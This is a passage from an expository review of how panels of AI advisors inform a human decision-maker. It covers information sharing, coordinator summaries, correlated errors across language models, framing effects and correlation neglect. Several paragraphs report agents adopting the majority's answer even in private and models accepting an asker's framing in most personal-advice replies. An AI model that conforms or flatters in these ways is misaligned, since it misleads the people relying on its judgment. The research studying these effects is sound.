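For example, if γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so a group could recover even if dissenting agents gave in half the time.

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for a private answer in a separate query and compared it with the agent's public answer. On the hiring task, the reasoning models were above the threshold under every instruction, mainly because they readily adopted the majority's answer in private too. When the experimenters replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion lost nearly all its benefit, which supports the model's causal explanation. But the model leaves out the possibility that an agent reveals a private fact and changes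 other agents' minds, and it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority.

Agents gave in least often on HiddenBench, where each unique fact rules out an option, and more often on the hiring task, where one note changes a count by one. The outage is more like the hiring task. Each system's unique finding is modest evidence compared with three shared facts, so it gives the system only a weak reason to keep disagreeing with the others.

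### Advisors who report separately

A system that reports only to the manager doesn't see what the majority thinks, so it can't give in to it. *The Deliberative Illusion* also found a smaller loss when agents didn't interact, which is encouraging. But those agents were restating evidence over several rounds, which is a different task from picking a few lines for a busy reader. There is little direct evidence on which unique facts AI advisors include when they report separately to a person.

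The closest work is Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026). In its experiments, agents send information to one final decision-maker, usually also a language model. The paper separates three requirements: the message must be able to carry the needed information, the sender must select the right facts, and the reader must use them correctly.

Their first example shows how a probability can carry no useful information. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, whatever it has seen. The two facts together settle the question, but no formula can recover the answer from two reports of 50%. In a larger version with several product features, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while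 forwarding the facts gave 60. A fixed rule chose which facts to forward, so this result doesn't show whether an AI advisor would pick them.

Probabilities were enough in another of their tasks, where three agents read independent sensors. Once corrected for the evidence that all the agents shared, the combined probabilities matched the exact answer in every case. The manager's worked example has the same independence, but the evacuation task does not, because the truck's destination matters only in combination with the fire.

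An advisor has trouble choosing what to report when it doesn't know what the others need. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each code, and limited the length of their messages. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the final reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the first agent sent the code beforehand, two versions of the model Qwen3.5 answered all 100 correctly. This advantage disappeared when a more compact format let the whole manual fit in one message.

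A reader can still make mistakes when advisors send everything. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen3.5 model received the complete table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when Chu and Shen allowed it much more reasoning. A manager reading four complete reports would not have that extra reasoning, so she could still miss the fact she needs even if the panel included it.

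### Summaries by a coordinating AI

A coordinating AI can do this reading for her. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a coordinator that assigns work to other agents, collects their reports and returns a summary. In the summary, the coordinator includes references to the evidence and reports whether the question is resolved. The manager can check the summary only if she follows those references.

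The coordinator is also a single point of failure. In an analysis of four kinds of multi-agent system, *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributed 32.4% of failed tasks to the individual workers and a substantial majority to the coordinator. These figures also cover planning and scheduling, so they don't measure how many failures came from facts that a summary left out.

Li and colleagues tested a limited form of coordination by adding a "secretary" that summarized what the agents had disclosed after each round. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The secretary could summarize only facts that agents had already stated, so the large gain for Gemini-2.5-Flash suggests that its agents had been disclosing useful facts and then neglecting them, and that failure to share was not the only problem. The size of the gain may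 also depend on the choice of tasks, since the same model had scored 55.0% without a secretary on the full benchmark.

Imel and colleagues measured more directly how much summarizing reduces accuracy. They scripted discussions in which the agents stated every fact, asked a model to summarize the transcript, and had another copy of the model decide from the summary alone. They told the summarizer to keep every distinct piece of evidence within a word limit. Accuracy fell substantially for Qwen2.5-7B, from about 70% with all the facts to 51.3% with the summary, but only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 62% to 59.0%. Larger models might summarize better.

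Telling the coordinator to put rare facts first works well when those facts are the helpful ones, as they always are in HiddenBench. There, both small models reached about 88% when they decided from a short list that favored the facts stated by the fewest agents. To test other cases, Imel and colleagues wrote 60 new decision problems and changed who held which facts while keeping the facts the same. When the widely known facts were right and the rare ones misled, the rarest-first rule produced only 18% to 40% correct decisions. Averaged over all the arrangements, it did no better than choosing facts at random.

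A rule that kept facts relevant to the decision did better on average, but in the classic hidden profile it scored 20 to 32 points below the rarest-first rule, because the misleading shared facts were also relevant. Under every rule, success depended on whether the retained facts together favored the correct option. A coordinator has no simple way to ensure this, since it would have to know the correct option first.

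Even a complete list of facts can mislead the model that reads it. Imel and colleagues labeled each fact with the agents who had stated it. In the classic hidden profile, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with these labels and 97.2% without them. The model gave extra weight to facts that several agents had stated, even though the experimenters had given those facts to everyone. But removing the labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B when the widely known facts pointed to the right answer.

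A correct recommendation can also come with an incomplete account of the evidence. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used medical cases and disaster reports to score both a group of agents' answers and its record of the facts. When all the facts were reliable but split among the agents, the score for the record fell by about 34% compared with full information. The accuracy of the answers fell by only 7% to 12%, because a question often depends on a few of the facts.

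The missing facts can matter for later decisions. The manager might receive the right advice about the storage unit and then use the same summary to decide which customers to warn. If the coordinator left out the complaints because they weren't needed for the first decision, the manager would have no sign that the summary was inadequate for the second.

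## Errors and framings that AI advisors share

Even when all four systems tell the manager everything they have found, she can still choose wrongly if they have all made the same mistake, because four matching reports give her little reason to check any of them. How likely the systems are to share a mistake depends on what they have in common.

### What advisors can have in common

Advisors can share source documents. All four systems read the incident ticket, so if an engineer entered the wrong release time, all four will reason from the wrong time, even if four different companies built them.

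AI advisors can also share training. Those that run on the same language model, or on models built from a common base, tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

The wording of a request can push every answer the same way. If the manager asks each system "The release broke payments, didn't it?", each may lean toward yes, even if the systems share no documents or training.

A framing can also leave out an option or a consideration, as when the only question in the ticket is whether to roll back the release. Framing determines which options come up at all, so it differs from leading wording, which favors one of the options under discussion. Researchers often call both "framing effects".

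Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Adding a second model doesn't correct an error in the ticket or make a leading question neutral, and correcting the ticket still leaves the question leading. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that forecasting agents herded less when each received different evidence than when all received the same evidence. It also reports that discussion made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of one model.

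### How often models make the same mistake

Two good advisors agree whenever both are right, so agreement alone doesn't reveal a shared mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a ranking run by Stanford, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a ranking hosted by HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

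Two models' mistakes matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. They also matched more often when both models were accurate overall, even if different companies had built them. The models a manager would most want on her panel are therefore more likely to make the same mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar overlap in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the known outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability and correlated the resulting errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 that they rise and fall together exactly. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.74,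 0.75 and 0.82, which hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes on average, an error that averaging their forecasts can't remove.

Some of this correlation would arise between any two forecasters, because Spiro compared both sets of forecasts with the same outcomes. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The same effect applies to human forecasters, yet Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them. Those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

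### The effective number of advisors

The more correlated the advisors' errors are, the less they cancel in an average. Suppose that the errors of N advisors all have the same variance, σ², and that every pair has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of n independent advisors would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of advisors*, which is how many independent advisors would be as informative as the correlated panel:

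effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For ten advisors with an error correlation r of 0.68, the formula gives an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more advisors hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.5 here.

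| Error correlation | Four advisors are worth | Ten advisors are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same small language model answering separately. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer.

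They also simulated a prediction market, in which agents bet on the answers and the price served as the group's estimate. A market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66% and 70%, which fits the formula's prediction that extra copies add almost nothing. A test about misconceptions may exaggerate the problem, since models learn the same popular errors from the same texts.

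The formula also applies to shared documents. In the outage example, any two systems have three of their four facts in common. If all the facts are equally strong and independent given the truth, the errors in two systems' log-odds have a correlation of 3/4, and the four systems are equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.75) = 1.23 independent advisors. Each system has four facts, so averaging the four judgments gives the manager as much information as about five facts (1.23 × 4 = 4.9), but the panel has seven. The effective number measures what she gains by averaging, and she could learn more by asking the systems for their facts.

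### One model in several roles

An easy way to build a panel is to give one model several roles, such as network expert and hardware expert. A role can change what the model looks for and how readily it objects. But the role doesn't add evidence or fill gaps in what the model learned, so the model can fail on the same question in every role.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested three GPT-5.5 agents that had to decide whether a body of evidence supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions, an advocate defended the claim, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every detail. All three read the same evidence and exchanged arguments. Across 1,950 examples, the advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the others, at 0.52 with the advocate's and 0.65 with the expert's. Averaging the three correlations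 gives an effective number of independent agents of about 1.3, although exchanging arguments may have made the agents' errors more alike.

Better instructions did little to change this. Ji used an automated search to produce seven alternative sets of role instructions, and 49 of 120 test examples stayed wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. The best alternative corrected seven examples, but the panel had previously declined to give a verdict on all seven, so the new instructions made it more likely to give a verdict without giving it any new evidence.

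Roles reduced shared errors more in the prediction-market study. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, including a skeptic and a domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. That raised the effective number of independent opinions from about 1.6 to 2.05, still far short of ten. Accuracy did not clearly change.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically when several models trained on the same data will all fail on the same case. Some failures depend on random choices made during training, so retraining with new ones can help. Others come from a gap in the data. If a rare kind of case makes up a fraction p of the total, a training sample of n cases has probability (1 − p)^n of containing none of that kind. For a kind that makes up 1% of cases, that probability is 37% with 100 training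 cases and 13% with 200. Every model trained on a sample that lacks that kind of case may fail on it, however many models there are.

Unlike Ji's agents, each of the manager's systems has its own stream of data as well as a role, so her panel contains separate evidence. But if all four run on one model whose training data had little about failing storage units, they could still misread their separate evidence in the same way.

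### Panels of different models

Using different models helps, but only modestly. Begin and colleagues compared four model families of similar size and found an average error correlation of 0.40 between models from different families. By the formula, ten advisors with that correlation are worth about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of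 nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

In this panel, models from different companies were only slightly more independent than models from the same company. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

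Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact checking and code review. They estimated correlations on an underlying scale of how strongly a model leans toward approval, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Repeated answers from the same model were close to copies, with a median correlation of 1.00. Correlations between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6.

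They also show that a correlated majority keeps making errors however large it becomes. If each advisor is right with probability p and the underlying correlation is ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of advisors is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If each advisor is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14% of the time. A single advisor would be wrong 20% of the time.

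Researchers are less sure why models from different companies make the same errors. Spiro suggests that the models learn from overlapping internet text, are tuned on human feedback in similar ways and have similar architectures, but didn't test these explanations. Begin and colleagues did test *preference tuning*, which trains a model to favor the kind of answer that raters prefer. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, this step raised the error correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so an untuned model is unlikely to be a better advisor. Because the test compared copies of one model, it doesn't show that tuning makes different companies' models err alike.

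When accurate models give similar answers, it can be worth adding a somewhat less accurate model whose answers differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models made highly correlated forecasts. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others.

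### Questions that are hard for everyone

Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard for any advisor. Suppose every model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Two models that have nothing in common are then each right 60% of the time. Both are wrong on 25% of questions, compared with 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their errors were spread evenly, because the errors cluster on the hard half. Their error correlation is 0.375, close to what Kohli and Begin and colleagues measured between different models.

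In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that studies of shared error can call agreement excessive only relative to some baseline, and that the usual baseline accounts for each model's accuracy but not each question's difficulty. They reanalyzed data from the Helm and HuggingFace rankings with a statistical model that estimates both ability and difficulty. The remaining correlations were much smaller than under the usual baselines, and some became negative.

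Jo and colleagues infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a gap in knowledge that all the models share looks like a hard question. They demonstrate this weakness by analyzing only OpenAI's models. The correlation among these seemed to vanish, then reappeared as they added other companies' models. The small correlations on Helm could therefore mean that its models share little, or that they share so much that the method can't detect it. Jo and colleagues don't claim to know which. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

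This objection weakens some findings more than others. On the HuggingFace data, the models formed two clusters, which matched who had developed them, or what they were developed from, better than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share something beyond question difficulty. Comparisons on the same questions, such as the finding that copies of one model are more alike than different models and the effect of preference tuning, are also fairly safe because the difficulty is the same on both sides. The raw levels of agreement and correlation are weaker evidence of shared training, because neither the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found on Helm nor Spiro's correlations account for difficulty.

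Kohli avoids the circularity by measuring difficulty with the answers of 100 human annotators, treating questions on which they disagreed more as harder. On the main set, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting, or 13.5% when it was graded more finely. Kohli also simulated panels of people by drawing ten of the annotators' answers to each question. Across three sets of questions, these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. Because the draws were independent, this loss came entirely from some questions being harder than others. The nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5, so their shared errors appear to come from more than the questions that divide people. But a question that people find easy may still be hard for any language model.

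Why the advisors make the same error matters less when the manager decides how much to trust a unanimous panel than when she decides what to change. Errors that coincide because an outage is hard to diagnose are no more likely to cancel out than errors from shared training. However, a different model can fill a gap in training but may not help with a problem that every model gets wrong.

### Answers that lean toward the question

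Rewording a question neutrally seems to have little effect on shared errors, unlike wording that favors an answer. When Kohli rephrased the request or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. It keeps the facts of each case fixed and varies the question, which could name the right answer or a wrong one, add a selective premise, or use a negative form. In one case, somebody wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the correct legal category is "courts". In the paper's illustration, a model answers yes when asked whether this is a courts question, and yes again when asked whether it is a consumer question.

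In tests of nine models from four families, a model could have good accuracy on individual versions yet almost never answer every version of a case correctly. This standard is very strict. A case could have more than 50 yes-or-no versions, and a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would get all of 54 versions right in only 6% of cases. The result therefore shows that wording matters, but not how far a typical leading question would move an answer.

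For a panel, the direction of the shift matters as well as its size, because if a leading request moves every advisor's answer the same way, the average moves too. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that comparative wording caused errors in a consistent direction even in arithmetic, where the answer isn't open to interpretation. But tests of individual models don't show how often one request would move a whole panel in the same direction.

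People asking for advice often build their own view into the question. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that eight models accepted the asker's framing in 90% of their responses to requests for personal advice. This suggests that a manager who presents the outage as a software problem will usually get answers about software. However, *FIGS* (2026) reports that ELEPHANT's measure also gives high framing scores to correct replies. Most askers have described their situation accurately, so accepting their framing is often reasonable, and the 90% figure doesn't show how often models accept a framing they should have challenged.

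### Options that no advisor raises

There is even less evidence about missing options. Studies of error need questions with known answers, and most have the models choose from a list of options, so an option that isn't on the list can't appear in the results. The closest evidence comes from open-ended questions and business advice.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two main groups, in which time was a river or a weaver. Across a wider set of open-ended requests, the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight different models on average, so the similarity was between models as well as within each one.

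Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses and the weaver in 13.6%. They also object that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, which would make almost any set of answers look alike. As a stricter baseline, they used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The original study's pairs still passed that study's threshold for high similarity two to three times as often. But nobody has a matching set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be no more uniform than people.

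Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to several leading models. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly favored differentiation over competing with a standard product, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term strategies. Levina (2026) writes that this pattern held across thousands of simulations. A manager who consulted several of these models could mistake their agreement for a judgment about her company when it mostly reflected current management fashion.

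In those dilemmas, the models neglected details of the company's situation, but the researchers had supplied both options. To test directly whether advisors notice a missing option, researchers could give several of them facts that point to an option the question leaves out, then count how many mention it. The manager's systems have such facts about the storage unit.

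## Counting the same evidence twice

Once the manager has all four reports, she has to judge how much each one adds to the others. If she neglects the correlation between them, she counts the incident ticket again with each report. Economists and psychologists have measured correlation neglect mostly with advice that did not come from AI, but two papers from 2026 analyze how much worse off it leaves a person with one AI advisor.

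### Four computers and three intermediaries

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average but contained random error. Half of the participants saw these four estimates. The other half saw A's estimate and messages from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. The instructions explained all this, and participants had to answer test questions about it correctly before they could start.

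In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants in the correlated condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These messages contain the same information, because anyone who knows that A's estimate was 12 can work back to B's (2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9). But averaging the four messages gives 9.88, with 62.5% of the weight on A's estimate and 12.5% on each of the others, because A's estimate makes up all of one message and half of each of the other three. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the original estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the messages.

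Enke and Zimmermann describe an answer with one number, χ, which they call naivety:

answer = average of all four estimates + 3/8 × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

A person who removes the repetition completely has a χ of 0, and one who averages the messages has a χ of 1. In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report a median χ of 0.68 in the correlated condition and 0.05 in the other. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. People in the correlated condition earned about €2.70 less, a difference equal to almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

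Most participants corrected for the repetition either almost fully or hardly at all, so the median does not mean that the typical participant half understood the problem. The naive answers were right on average over many tasks, because A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. On any one task, though, they moved too far in the direction of A's error, so their average accuracy is little help to a manager with one outage to resolve.

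### Why people miss the repetition

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, people spent longer on the tasks but neglected the correlation just as much. People with better school grades and reasoning scores neglected it less.

The number of messages mattered more. With only two computers and one intermediary, the neglect disappeared, though this version was very easy because the intermediary's message was the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but sent their estimates through three intermediaries. The first intermediary's message was still the right answer, so the task needed no extra arithmetic, yet average naivety rose by 0.34. In another version, people switched between correlated and uncorrelated tasks and were reminded each time which kind they had. This lowered naivety by 0.25, again with the arithmetic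 unchanged. They conclude that people mostly have trouble noticing the repetition and thinking it through.

By this account, a longer list of reports could make the manager worse at spotting what they have in common, and a reminder about the ticket could help her. But the participants knew that each intermediary had averaged two estimates, so they could undo the averaging. The manager can't do that with four reports that give only the figure 88%.

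### Several reports from one source

The Bonn experiment used bare numbers. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people make the same mistake with written arguments. Participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would keep improving. The 80 people in each condition all read one unfavorable article. In the "true consensus" condition, they also read four favorable articles that each cited a different expert. In the "false consensus" condition, all four favorable articles cited the same expert. In the "no consensus" condition, they read only one favorable article.

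The table shows how much more confident people were than those in the no-consensus condition, in this experiment and four variations on it.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Articles, with sources recalled before the rating | +14 | +11 |
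| Articles, only people who had called different sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four rows, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. Participants could usually pick out the names of the experts they had read about, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. In the essay version, every favorable essay contained the same six facts, so three more essays citing the same source only repeated them.

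The fourth row gives the strongest reason to doubt that understanding the principle is enough. Half of the participants had said before reading that agreement among different sources would be more believable, yet they were not significantly less swayed by the repeated source. But that comparison included only about 80 people, so the 6-point gap could be a real but partial discount. Yousif and colleagues also found signs of a partial discount in the third experiment after they removed the most extreme ratings.

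People did discount repetition in the bear experiment, where the sources were students who either had or hadn't seen the animal. It was easy to see that four articles quoting one witness reported only one sighting. With an economic forecast, a reader might reasonably suppose that several journalists chose the same expert because she was the best one to ask. That reasoning is weaker for the manager's panel, where all four systems rely on the same ticket because somebody gave it to them.

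Later work suggests that the illusion has limits. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts in favor of genetically modified crops that cited either different experts or the same one. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first four posts, then kept rising with new experts but leveled off with the repeated one. A second experiment with posts against the crops produced the same pattern.

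A panel of four is therefore about the size at which people in these experiments failed to tell the difference. People also vary a good deal. Connor Desai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources and accounted for the group's small average preference.

### Opinions selected for agreement

Sources can also be dependent because someone selected them for agreeing. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), people estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. On half the trials, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they were the ones closest to the participant's first answer, and participants were told this on screen. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes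 the procedure.

Yaniv and colleagues reported at a 2008 conference that participants were more accurate with random estimates but more confident with estimates selected for closeness to their first answers. Given the chance to bet on their final answers, participants bet on 58% of trials with selected estimates and 42% with random ones. The selected estimates reassured people even though such estimates can't show that a first answer was far off. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, the researchers add that participants had no reason to suspect the advisors of colluding.

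A leading request from the manager could produce the same kind of agreement. She may also give too little weight to the one system that disagrees. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky found that people who saw two, four or eight estimates of historical dates heavily discounted those far from their own. If the manager has already formed a view from the ticket, she would find it easiest to dismiss a system that disagrees because of something only it found.

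### A model of one person and one AI advisor

None of these experiments shows when double counting makes advice worse than no advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, derive an answer for one person with one AI advisor.

In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI had just picked up the same sign on the same X-ray as the doctor, the probability would stay at 6.5%, but a doctor who ignored the correlation would still believe it was 83.1%.

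The main model is about estimating an unknown quantity, such as a temperature or a cost. Its central measure is *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so a variance of 0.25 gives a precision of 4. The precisions of independent sources can be added together, like weights of evidence on the log-odds scale.

Before seeing any specific evidence, the person has a prior estimate with precision p. Her own evidence has precision h, and the AI's recommendation has precision a. She and the AI draw on a common pool of facts, and the overlap L is the share of the AI's facts that she already has. If the AI used eight facts and she knew six of them, L would be 0.75. The loss is the expected squared error of her final estimate, which is 1/(p + h) without the AI's recommendation.

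A person who ignores the overlap weights each source by its precision:

estimate = (p × prior + h × own evidence + a × AI's recommendation) / T, where T = p + h + a

If the three sources had independent errors, the loss would be 1/T. But the person's error and the AI's error have a covariance of L/h because of the facts they share. The weights on those two sources are h/T and a/T, so the covariance adds 2 × (h/T) × (a/T) × (L/h) to the loss, which simplifies to 2La/T². The total is

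expected loss = 1/T + 2La/T²

Suppose all three precisions are 1, so T is 3. The table compares a person who ignores the overlap with one who accounts for it perfectly.

| Overlap | Loss without the AI | Loss with the AI, allowing for overlap | Loss with the AI, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
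| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

At an overlap of 0.75, double counting cancels the benefit of the AI's new facts. Beyond that point, the person would do better without the AI, even though its recommendation is as precise as her own evidence. At full overlap, the AI only repeats what she already knows. Her best estimate is halfway between her prior and her evidence, but because she counts the evidence twice, she moves two thirds of the way from her prior to the evidence. Her loss becomes (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56.

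She wouldn't notice the problem from her own calculations, because she believes the sources are independent and would put her expected loss at 0.33 in every row.

Amin and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off. The benefit of an AI's advice equals the value of its new information to an ideal reasoner, minus a penalty for how far the person's decision is from the ideal one. At an overlap of 0.75 in the table, the value and the penalty are both about 0.03. An ideal reasoner has no penalty, so they can never do worse with advice than without it. Any harm in the model therefore comes from how the person uses the advice.

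### Low, intermediate and high overlap

The model's predictions change with the overlap. When less than half of the AI's facts are already familiar, even a weak AI improves the person's estimate. When more than half are familiar, the AI helps only if

a > (p + h) × (2L − 1)

A weak AI with a high overlap brings few new facts, and they don't make up for the double counting.

Amin and colleagues also compare the assisted person with an AI that decides alone. With p and h both equal to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, the person alone does best when the AI's precision is below 0.68. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the person with the AI does best. Above 1.10, the AI alone does best, because the person's double counting makes a good recommendation worse.

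Once the overlap exceeds 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)), which is 0.75 when p and h both equal 1, there is no middle range. Above this limit, combining the two through a person who ignores the overlap is never best, so the more precise of the two should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues describe automation as ultimately unavoidable as AI improves. Their result depends on people never learning to allow for overlap, and on the overlap staying about the same as AI improves. They prove the second condition for an AI that picks up facts at random from a fixed pool. A new sensor that records things the person can't see would lower the overlap, and so would training AI systems to predict what people miss, which they recommend.

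### Yes-or-no decisions

The manager is choosing between two actions, so the squared error of an estimate is a poor measure of how well she does. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions, using log-odds. A person who ignores the overlap multiplies the AI's log-odds by a number for trust, then adds the result to her own log-odds. A trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and 0.5 gives it half.

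Counting only part of the evidence twice can change a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a manager has read a ticket containing two facts in favor of option A, and has three findings of her own against it. If each counts for one point, her total is 2 − 3 = −1, so she prefers option B. An advisor that has read only the ticket then reports +2. If she adds this to her total, she gets +1 and switches to A, even though the report is based on facts she had already counted. Counting all the evidence twice wouldn't change her decision, because her total would be −2, which still favors B. The same is true of any yes-or-no decision, since doubling the total doesn't change its sign.

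This also explains how a more capable AI can lower accuracy. In the model, an agent's capability is the average log-odds its evidence adds toward the right answer. A person with a capability of 1 is right 76.0% of the time when deciding alone. Suppose the overlap is 0.9 and she trusts the AI fully. An AI of capability 0.1 lowers her accuracy to 75.4%. One of capability 0.3 lowers it further, to 75.1%, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. She gets back to 76.0% only when the AI's capability reaches 0.8. The loss is about one percentage point at worst, so in this example the main risk is that the advice doesn't help.

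Too little trust can offset the double counting. If the same person gave the AI of capability 0.3 only half weight, she would be right 75.8% of the time instead of 75.1%. In general, a weak AI can do harm only when

L > 1 − trust/2

so the danger starts at an overlap of 0.5 with full trust and at 0.75 with half trust. But low trust also wastes the advice of a strong AI, which then reaches the point of doing better alone sooner. Kong and colleagues conclude that the best level of trust depends on the AI's capability and overlap, and that full trust isn't always the right target.

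### Estimates from ChatBench

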